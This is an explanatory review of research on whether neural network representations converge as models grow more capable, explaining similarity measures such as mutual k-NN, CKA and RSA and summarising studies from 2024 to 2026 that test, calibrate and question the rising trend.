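# Whether the convergence of neural network representations levels off or reverses in stronger models

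## What similarity scores measure and how their rise could end

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through layers of simple numerical units called neurons. Training on examples sets the strength of the connections between them. The subject reached a wide audience with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that capable networks are all approaching one common way of representing the world. Its main evidence was a similarity score that rose with capability across the models tested. The score has a maximum of 1, and it reached 0.16 in the comparison of language models with vision models. It is not known whether the score would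 rise to 1 in much stronger systems, level off below 1 or start to fall.

### Representations and kernels

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer produces a number called its activation. The list of these activations is the network's representation of that input. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives a list, or vector, of 1,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in 1,000-dimensional space. According to Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, training usually places the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" close together and the vector for "truck" farther away.

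Comparing two networks neuron by neuron does not work, because the seventh neuron of one need not correspond to the seventh neuron of the other. Even two runs of the same algorithm on the same data start from different random numbers, so the vector for "cat" points in a different direction each time. Ramidi and Scharp point out that its relations to all the other vectors persist from run to run.

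Suppose two networks each have two neurons. Network A encodes "cat" as (1, 0), "kitten" as (0.96, 0.28) and "truck" as (0, 1). Network B encodes them as (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−1, 0). Network B's vectors are network A's rotated by 90 degrees, so no word has the same numbers in both. The inner product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. These vectors all have the same length, so a larger inner product means more similar directions. Both networks give 0.96 for cat and kitten, 0.28 for kitten and truck, and 0 for cat and truck.

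A network's kernel is the table of these values for every pair of inputs. If *f* is the function that turns an input into its representation, the entry for inputs *i* and *j* is K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A kernel over 1,000 inputs has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns regardless of how many neurons the network has, so a researcher can compare the kernels of a small network and a large one, or of a vision model and a language model.

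Any similarity score built on kernels ignores some differences between representations and registers others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that a score should ignore only rotation, the order of the neurons and overall scale. A score could also ignore any reversible stretching of one direction relative to another. But the paper proved that when a network has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a score gives the same result for every full-rank representation, meaning one in which no input's vector is a linear combination of the others. Such a score also discards information about how much a representation varies along each direction. This information matters because networks trained from different random starts develop similar directions of large variation.

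### Mutual k-NN, CKA and RSA

The score behind the figure of 0.16 is mutual k-NN, short for mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each input, one lists the *k* inputs that lie closest to it in network A, does the same in network B, and counts how many names appear on both lists. The score is the average share:

$$\text{mutual } k\text{-NN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs and N(i) is the list of neighbours of input *i*. Suppose *k* is 5 and, for three photographs, the two networks have 2, 3 and 1 of the five neighbours in common. The shares are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and their average is 0.4. The gallery is the set of inputs searched for neighbours. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and a gallery of 1,024 captioned images, so a score of 0.16 means the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours.

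Some overlap would arise by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 in this case before any search for the best-matching layers. They proposed a calibrated score on which zero is the level that randomly re-paired data would produce.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that mutual k-NN registers which inputs are neighbours but not how far away they are. It also ignores the order within each list of neighbours and anything beyond the *k*th neighbour. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, one network's lists include at most 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs of inputs.

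Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities in each network's kernel, the table of similarities between inputs. It centres each kernel by subtracting averages, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the tables' norms, which gives a score from 0 to 1. This is much like correlating two columns of similarities. CKA ignores rotation, neuron order and overall scale, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. In practice it also gives little weight to fine detail, because the directions along which the inputs vary most dominate the sum. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) shows that as a single direction comes to hold nearly all the variation, CKA ends up comparing only where the two networks place the inputs along that direction. In the networks studied there, a small number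 of inputs dominated that direction.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed a version of the same difficulty, that nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording. In the procedure described in *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), researchers record a system's activity pattern for each stimulus and compute a distance between every two patterns, commonly 1 minus their correlation. They then correlate the resulting table of distances with the table from the other system. An ordinary correlation stays the same if every distance in a table is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. A rank correlation, usually chosen when the relation may not be linear, uses only the order of the distances.

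A score of 1 therefore means full agreement only on what the measure compares. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order the measures by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. Two networks that agree exactly on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. A distortion that stretches long distances more than short ones can leave every neighbour list intact and still lower CKA. Shi and colleagues place the claim of Huh and colleagues at the top of this ordering, because it concerns all distances, and the evidence Huh and colleagues gave for it near the bottom. Even a mutual k-NN score of 1 would not establish everything the hypothesis claims.

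Huh and colleagues used the weaker test because they found only a very weak trend when they first tried CKA. They judged CKA too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

### The hypothesis and four possible endings

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, including different kinds of data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. On this view, an image and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a network that models either images or text well enough will recover the structure of the world behind them. Huh and colleagues propose three causes: fewer representations can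 serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to reach an optimum if one exists, and deep networks favor simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger. They hold that the convergence has an endpoint. Ramidi and Scharp think the evidence for shared structure is good but doesn't justify the Platonic conclusion, because the structure might come from the algorithms, from human brains or from conditions on Earth.

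The four rows below give invented similarity scores for six generations of models, each more capable than the one before. Each score measures how similar the models within one generation are to each other. All four rows start with the same three scores, which are all a researcher would have after testing three generations.

| Ending | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to identity | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
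| Saturation below identity | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Plateau that ends | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Reversal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

In a rise to identity, the score gets arbitrarily close to 1 as capability grows. In saturation below identity, the gains shrink as the score approaches a limit below 1, called an asymptote, which is 0.25 here. A plateau is a range of capability over which the score does not measurably change, whether or not it rises again afterwards. In a reversal, the score falls while capability keeps growing. Here, the sixth-generation models are the best of the series but differ from one another nearly as much as the first-generation models do.

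These endings are harder to tell apart with only part of the data than the table suggests. No score can exceed 1, so gains must eventually shrink even if representations are becoming identical, and shrinking gains alone don't show which limit the scores are approaching. A researcher who had only the first five generations of the plateau row might reasonably report an asymptote of 0.20, which the sixth generation would show to be wrong.

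### Networks, modalities and brains

Discussions of convergence often combine comparisons within one modality, or kind of data, with comparisons across modalities, though the two trends need not end the same way. To compare two vision models, researchers give both the same photographs and compare their kernels. Comparing models across modalities requires paired data. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared the kernel over the pictures with the kernel over the captions. Captions omit much of what the pictures contain, so the language models lack information that the vision models receive. This gap doesn't arise when two vision models process the same photographs.

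Models can also be compared with people, by brain activity or by behaviour, and the two measures can give different results. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) tracked both as vision models and their training sets grew. The match to activity in the primate brain pathway that supports object recognition levelled off in every condition tested, but the match to behaviour kept improving, following a power law (each multiplication of scale by a given factor brought a proportionate improvement).

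Other studies comparing models with the brain have mixed results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) recounts earlier findings that image classifiers' scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark of likeness to the brain, rose with accuracy but flattened among the most accurate models. It also cites studies using RSA in which neither scale nor architecture significantly improved the match to human judgments of similarity. By contrast, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that as vision models perform better, they become more similar both to one another and to the human visual cortex. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and Szafraniec (2025) trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch and found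 the highest brain similarity in the largest ones with the most training on human-centric images. That is compatible with saturation, since the largest model can score highest even where the gains have almost vanished. The studies also differ in species, recordings and score, so it is hard to say that any one refutes another.

Results on behaviour are also mixed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on visual grouping, the way people see separate elements as parts of one whole. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those also matched people's pattern of errors as closely as people match one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. The four were all closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Superhuman accuracy is therefore compatible with human-like errors but does not reliably bring them about. The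 test compared answers, not representations, and a model could make different errors from people while arranging its inputs much as a person does.

A rising similarity score between models is weak evidence about how similar models are to people, because two networks can become more similar to each other while both become less similar to the human brain.

### Why the ending matters

John Wentworth stated the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It is the conjecture that for most physical systems the information relevant far away is much simpler than the system itself, that these compact summaries are the high-level concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarizes the motions of a vast number of molecules. If the hypothesis is true, AI systems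 will reliably acquire roughly human concepts, which would make it much easier to specify what people want from them. A comment under Wentworth's post separates a strong version, with one natural set of abstractions, from a weaker one in which abstractions need only be useful and several sets might serve. Identical representations in all capable networks would fit the strong version best, while similarity that levels off at a middling value would be compatible with the weaker one.

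Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite Huh and colleagues as evidence of convergence between AI systems. They also cite how easily children learn words and the human-interpretable structure that researchers find in networks. They add that the mathematics needed to guarantee convergence has been missing, and they propose conditions, called natural latents, to supply it. A rising similarity curve would support the hypothesis even without a theory of abstraction if one could safely extend it to systems far stronger than any yet measured, and if a similar curve held between models and people. But a curve that might level off at 0.25, or turn down somewhere past human ability, gives no such support, however steadily it has risen so far.

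## The rising trend and whether newer models continue it

The claim that similarity rises with capability rests mainly on two 2024 experiments by Huh and colleagues. The first compared vision models with one another, and the second compared language models with vision models. In 2026 two other groups repeated the second experiment with newer language models. One concluded that the rise had levelled off, and the other that it continues when the captions are good enough. Both findings can be correct, because the groups used different captions and statistical tests.

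### The experiments of 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, training objective and training data. They used the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark to grade each model by its transfer performance, meaning how well its representations serve for tasks other than the one it was trained on. They then grouped the models by performance, gave them all the same photographs of places, and averaged the mutual k-NN scores within each group. The models with the best transfer performance were the most alike, while the weak models differed from one another as well as from the strong ones.

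This experiment compares groups of models that existed at one time and does not follow any model as it improves. Sorting the models by performance also does not show how much of the similarity in the top group comes from competence and how much from similar training methods.

In the cross-modal experiment on the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, Huh and colleagues graded the language models by how well they predict text. A model that gives high probability to the words that actually follow can encode a text in few bits, so they defined the language-modelling score as 1 minus the number of bits the model needs per byte of text. A model that needs 0.6 bits per byte scores 0.4. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score and reached 0.16. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models.

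CLIP, a vision model that learns from images together with their captions, had the highest similarity to language models. That similarity fell after further training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so even in the original data, additional training could lower similarity.

Huh and colleagues also plotted similarity against performance on two tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, accuracy rose linearly with similarity. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level mathematics problems, accuracy stayed low over a long range of similarity and then climbed quickly, a pattern often called emergence. They expected the next generation of larger and better models to be even more alike.

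### Predicting newer models from older ones

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) checked that expectation in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, the ten neighbours and the search for the best-matching layers. They also kept 19 language models from the original study, ranging from a version of BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) to Llama 3 with 70 billion. They added 36 more recent models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, for a total of 55.

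They graded the models on six benchmarks. HellaSwag and GSM8K came from the original study. Wikitext, which tests how well a model predicts the text of Wikipedia articles, replaced the earlier text-prediction test. They also added ARC Challenge (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning).

For each benchmark, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 original models. The line gives a predicted similarity for any benchmark score. They then compared its predictions with the measured similarities of the recent models, using a quantity called out-of-sample R²:

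$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here *aᵢ* is the measured similarity of recent model *i*, *âᵢ* is the line's prediction for it, and *ā* is the average similarity of all the recent models. The name means that the recent models were not used to fit the line. The numerator is the sum of the line's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the average for every model, regardless of the benchmark. Perfect predictions give 1, predictions as accurate as guessing the average give 0, and worse predictions give a negative value.

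An invented example with three old and three new models shows how this can happen.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Measured similarity | Old line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Old 2 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Old 3 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| New 1 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| New 2 | 70% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| New 3 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The line fits the old models perfectly. For the new models, its errors are 0.01, 0 and 0.05, and their squares sum to 0.0026. The new models' values average 0.16, and the squares of their distances from that average sum to 0.0006. The out-of-sample R² is therefore 1 − 0.0026/0.0006, or about −3.3.

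Each value below for the real models is an average over four sizes of DINOv2, the vision model they are compared with. A base model has been trained only to predict text, while a post-trained model has had further training, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length.

| Benchmark | 19 original models (fit) | 36 recent models | Recent base models only | Recent post-trained models only |
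|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

On the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line fits the recent models worse than their average does, with values from −1.75 to −0.58. Recent models that outperform Llama 3 70B are no more similar to DINOv2 than it is. The old trend partly holds on HellaSwag and Wikitext, with values of 0.30 and 0.49. Koepke and colleagues point out that these two benchmarks closely resemble language models' pretraining task, and that recent models have little room to improve on them.

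Of the four failures, ARC Challenge is the strongest evidence against the trend, because the original models followed the line closely (R² of 0.70) and the recent models departed from it. On MMLU, LogiQA2 and GSM8K, the line fit even the original models loosely, so there was a weaker trend to begin with. GSM8K has the worst result of the four, but Huh and colleagues had already found a nonlinear relation there, so extending a straight line would give poor predictions.

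Koepke and colleagues considered whether post-training could be responsible, since it might change a model's representations in ways unrelated to capability. They repeated the test on 25 recent base models and, separately, on 20 post-trained ones. The base models alone gave values from −5.11 to −1.34 on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute, because the post-trained models gave lower values on all six benchmarks.

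The two positive results also disappear after the split. This is partly because the test now compares each group with its own average, so the difference between the two groups no longer counts as variation the line could explain. Some of the apparent success on HellaSwag and Wikitext may have come from that difference.

The scores might also have flattened because the vision model, rather than the language models, had reached its limit. They flattened against all four sizes of DINOv2, including the largest, so a lack of capacity in one small vision model is an unlikely cause. But all four belong to the same family, and Koepke and colleagues left scaling the vision and language models together to future work.

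A negative out-of-sample R² counts against the old line, but it does not by itself show that similarity has stopped rising. If the three new models in the invented example had scored 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17, their scores would rise just as steeply as those of the old models, only from a lower start, and the R² would still be −2.4. The case for flattening therefore also depends on the graph, where the stronger recent models show no further rise. When Koepke and colleagues replaced mutual k-NN with calibrated versions of RSA and CKA, the old line failed on all six benchmarks, and smoothed curves through all 55 models flattened over the range of the recent ones.

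### Other measurements on the Wikipedia captions

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) took their own measurements on the same 1,024 pairs, using the base size of DINOv2. Qwen2.5 scored 0.125 with 3 billion parameters, 0.118 with 7 billion and 0.154 with 72 billion. Llama 3 70B scored 0.151. The largest Qwen2.5 model was the most similar to DINOv2, so size still helps in these figures, but a 24-fold increase in parameters added only about 0.03. None of the four models scored above the 0.16 from 2024.

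A much smaller text model did pass it. Balestriero and LeCun trained a network of 109 million parameters on texts that accompany 940 million web images, without showing it the images. The network learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. It reached 0.184, averaged over three training runs. A fourth run with a different setting reached 0.121, and including it lowers the average to 0.168. When they trained the same network on the same texts to predict the next word, as language models do, it reached 0.111.

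A text model can therefore exceed the level near 0.15 on these captions. If language models have levelled off there, the cause may be next-word prediction rather than a limit on what text can convey about images. However, a program that processes images with CLIP wrote most of the captions, so the text could contain some information about how vision models organise images.

### Whether better captions restore the trend

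A Wikipedia caption may name a town hall without mentioning its tower or the square in front of it. When a caption leaves out most of the image, a better language model can extract little more from it than a weaker one. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such captions were hiding the trend.

They compared 21 language models from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Besides the Wikipedia pairs, they used CC3M images with short machine-written captions and DOCCI images with long, detailed captions written by people. They again used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, and repeated the measurement on five random samples when the set was large enough.

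Herbst and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and similarity was 0.66 on DOCCI, 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.26 on CC3M. With 21 models, the CC3M correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero. On DOCCI, the correlation with ARC Challenge was 0.73. Correcting for chance agreement left both DOCCI figures unchanged. Koepke and colleagues found an R² of 0.43 for MMLU among the original 19 models on Wikipedia, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The relation that Herbst and colleagues found with DOCCI's detailed captions was therefore about as strong as the older models' relation on Wikipedia.

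To test whether caption length explained the difference, Herbst and colleagues had a language model shorten the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their original length. The short version of one caption, which describes a stuffed bear, omits the colour of its paws, the moulding on the wall and the direction of the light, but keeps the bear, its hat and bow, the floor and dresser, the nearby toys and a mention of light. The scores fell, but the correlation with MMLU was still 0.59. They conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative but don't need to be long.

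That is a reasonable reading, although the experiment doesn't fully isolate the captions, because DOCCI, CC3M and Wikipedia differ in their images as well as their text. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on so few models. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66, and about 0.04 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46.

GSM8K remained an exception, as its scores had no significant correlation with similarity on DOCCI and no consistent one on the other sets. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC Challenge require factual knowledge of the world, some of which vision models also learn from images, while arithmetic has much less to do with how things look. If that is right, the shape of the curve depends on which capability is on the horizontal axis. A series of models that improved mainly at mathematics could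 show a long plateau in similarity to vision models, even if the models lost no knowledge of the visible world.

### How the two results fit together

A correlation across all models can be high even when the strongest ones have stopped rising. In the invented example above, the correlation across all six models is 0.85, but the three new models show no upward trend among themselves, and the old line's out-of-sample R² is −3.3. The weak models account for most of the correlation. Herbst and colleagues also tested old and weak models, such as BLOOMZ, so their 0.66 is compatible with either a continued rise or one that levels off near the top.

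Herbst and colleagues show that more capable models tend to be more similar to DINOv3 when the captions are informative, at least if capability is measured by performance on MMLU or ARC Challenge. They did not fit a line to older models and test it on newer ones. Their largest model may also be smaller than that of Koepke and colleagues. Their experiments fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter.

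Koepke and colleagues show that the 2024 relation fails to predict recent models' scores on the 2024 captions. They can't tell from this test whether the models have stopped becoming more similar to vision models or whether the captions contain too little visual information to reveal further increases in similarity. Balestriero and LeCun's result weakens the second explanation somewhat, because a text model scored higher on the same captions, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for models trained in the ordinary way.

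The obvious next experiment would combine the two designs by fitting the line to older models using the DOCCI captions, then testing it on the strongest recent models, including those with 70 billion parameters or more. A positive out-of-sample R² would be good evidence that the captions caused the flattening. A negative R², together with no visible rise among the strongest models, would suggest that the models themselves caused it.

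### Galaxies, sound, video and simulated worlds

Evidence from other kinds of data is more limited, and it shows similarity rising in some settings but not in others. Koepke and colleagues compared language models with a video model and an audio model. Stronger language models were slightly more similar to the video model. Similarity to the audio model barely changed as the language models got stronger, possibly because the audio captions were so brief.

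In astronomy, researchers can test models' representations against the physical properties of galaxies, a standard independent of the models. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave observations of galaxies to eleven families of models, most of which had seen few or no galaxies in training. The observations included images from ground-based telescopes, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The researchers then checked how well a linear formula could estimate a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift (a measure of distance) from a model's representation. The estimates were generally more accurate for larger models.

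Borrell and colleagues then counted how often similarity increased with model size. In some comparisons, they checked whether neighbouring sizes within one family became more alike as the models grew, for example whether medium and large were more alike than small and medium. In others, they checked whether a larger model represented two kinds of observation of the same galaxies more similarly. Calibrated mutual k-NN rose in 60 of 96 cases (62%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. CKA showed no significant trend.

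The 62% combines two opposite patterns. Similarity rose in 51 of 69 cases outside the DINOv3 family, but in only 9 of 27 within it. An earlier version of *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, reported a general increase in similarity with model capacity.

The exception probably arises because DINOv3's smaller models are distilled, meaning they are trained to reproduce the output of a much larger teacher model. Borrell and colleagues found that the larger student models generally matched the teacher more closely but were less similar, on average, to the other families. Their ability to recover the physical properties held steady or improved with size. This is a small case of similarity to other models falling without any loss of capability. It comes from one family with an unusual training target, so it doesn't show that capability itself drives models apart.

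PaliGemma, which combines a vision model with a language model, also went against the trend in comparisons between kinds of observation. Its larger versions add capacity only to the language part, and the largest recovered less of the physics than the smaller ones did. In this case, similarity and relevant ability fell together, as one would expect from the original trend.

Performance predicted similarity better than size did. Within families, the similarity between models of neighbouring sizes had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.72 with how well the larger model recovered the physical properties. Across families, with DINOv3 left out, the correlation between a model's performance and its average similarity to the others was about 0.45. The significance tests on the 96 cases probably overstate the certainty, because they treat the cases as independent even though neighbouring pairs share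 a model.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how similarity changes during training. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li and colleagues attached the same kind of prediction network to several vision models and trained each combination in five simulated environments, with tasks such as crossing a maze or moving a rope. They used the prediction network attached to the smallest DINOv2, after ten passes through the training data, as a fixed reference. Over ten passes, the networks attached to two other vision models, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to this reference in most environments.

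The network attached to ResNet, a vision model with an older architecture, stayed far from the reference throughout. Poor performance doesn't fully explain this, because the network succeeded in the maze task 76% of the time, slightly more often than the networks attached to the three larger DINOv2 models, which were the most similar to the reference. Architecture seems to have mattered more than success at the task.

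Li and colleagues also tested whether similar networks were interchangeable. They joined the first three layers of one prediction network to the last three of another and trained only small connecting pieces. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP reached the goal in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a harder environment with a wall. In the wall environment, success dropped to 2% or less when the first three layers came from the MAE network.

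When training was extended to about 50 passes, similarity no longer rose steadily. It rose in some cases and stayed level or fell in others, though the models kept roughly the same order. These curves show similarity during the training of small networks, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens as models become more capable from one generation to the next.

### How far up the measurements reach

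All the language models in these studies are open-weight, and the studies do not include the strongest systems in use. Computing a similarity score requires a model's activations. Developers of open-weight models publish the connection strengths, so anyone with enough computing power can run such a model and record its activations. Outside users of a closed model receive only its answers, so they can't compute the score.

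The largest language model compared with vision models is Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters. The most capable is probably Qwen3.5-27B, which *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) measures alongside smaller models of the same family. The most advanced models in the trend check by Koepke and colleagues, among them Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and a 70-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025. They are about a year or more behind the strongest systems of December 2026, which are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Progress was rapid that year, so the gap in capability is wide, and no published similarity score covers it.

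The gap is hard to show on the existing graphs because accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K cannot exceed 100%, and strong models already come close. Two models with almost the same accuracy on these benchmarks may differ greatly on harder tasks. Extending the curve to today's best models would require a measure of capability that still separates them, and the older models would need scores on it too.

Even with access to the activations of closed models, the results could be hard to interpret. The original experiment compared models trained on text alone with models trained mainly on images. As Huh and colleagues noted, systems such as GPT-4V and Gemini already handled both in 2024. If a system trained on both text and images is highly similar to a vision model, the shared training could be the reason, and the score would be weaker evidence about whether models trained on different kinds of data arrive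 at the same representation.

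## How the choice of measure changes the curve

Most of the rising curves described so far use mutual k-NN, which Huh and colleagues adopted after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. Later work applied other scores to the same models and 1,024 captioned images. Depending on the score, similarity rises with capability, stays almost flat, or is indistinguishable from chance. The differences come from the size of the networks, the number of inputs, and whether a score compares which inputs are close to each other or how close they are.

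### Chance similarity grows with width and depth

More capable models are usually wider (more neurons per layer) and deeper (more layers). Gröger and colleagues showed that both width and depth can raise similarity scores between networks that have nothing in common, so a rising curve could partly reflect model size rather than convergence.

The effect of width on CKA is easiest to see with random numbers. Suppose two networks each have *d* neurons, and their activations on *n* inputs are unrelated random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For each pair of neurons, one from each network, we can multiply their activations on every input, add up the *n* products and square the total. The numerator of CKA is the sum of these squares over all *d*² pairs. Each total combines *n* unrelated products, so its square averages *n*, not 0, and the numerator is about *nd*².

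The denominator uses the same calculation within each network. The *d* neurons paired with themselves contribute about *n*² each, and the other pairs contribute about *n* each. The result is

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{n^2d+nd^2}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.11 at width 128, 0.5 at width 1,024, and about 0.89 at width 8,192. When the width *d* is small compared with the number of inputs *n*, the formula gives roughly *d*/*n*, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derived. In the model pairs they tested, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

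Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower than the formula gives, but it still grows with width. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within the same family, always on 1,024 images, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the chance level of CKA and the combined width of the two models.

Measured CKA can rise just because networks get wider. In a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each network's kernel, the table of similarities between inputs, then has large values on the diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike, even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues proved that the problem remains when the networks do have something in common. In their example,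 the true CKA might be 0.25, but the value measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as width increases.

Mutual k-NN largely avoids this problem. Its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), does not depend on width, and the researcher can use the same *k* for every model.

Depth can affect the similarity score because researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond. They usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer vision model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. The highest of 3,200 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 288. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum over *M* pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(ln *M*), where C is a constant. Going from 288 pairs to 3,200 increases the second term by only about 19%, and adjacent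 layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. But the layer search can still inflate any score, including mutual k-NN.

### Removing the chance level

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by randomly shuffling the captions among the images, so a photograph of a bridge might be paired with a sentence about a bird. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the highest score. The shuffle preserves each network's width, depth and internal arrangement of inputs, and removes only the correct pairing between the two networks.

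After several hundred shuffles, they set a threshold *c* at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the observed score taken together. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a score of 1 remains 1.

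Calibration can change which pair of models is more similar. Suppose a pair of smaller models scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17, which is higher than the larger pair's calibrated score, although the larger pair scored higher before calibration. If thresholds rise steadily with model size, calibration can flatten a rising curve or turn it downward.

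### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to 12 language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
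|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation of one network onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, *k* = 10 | Which inputs are among the ten nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, *k* = 100 | Which inputs are among the hundred nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

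The Procrustes figures come from the 48 pairs that included a DINOv2 model, because Procrustes takes much longer to calibrate. Unbiased CKA already removes most of the effect of width. Its trend probably disappeared after calibration because the layer search had favoured deeper models.

From these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They found a similar pattern between language models and video models. Mutual k-NN rose clearly with language-model capability only when the video model was one of the two largest, so comparing an improving model with a weak one can flatten its curve.

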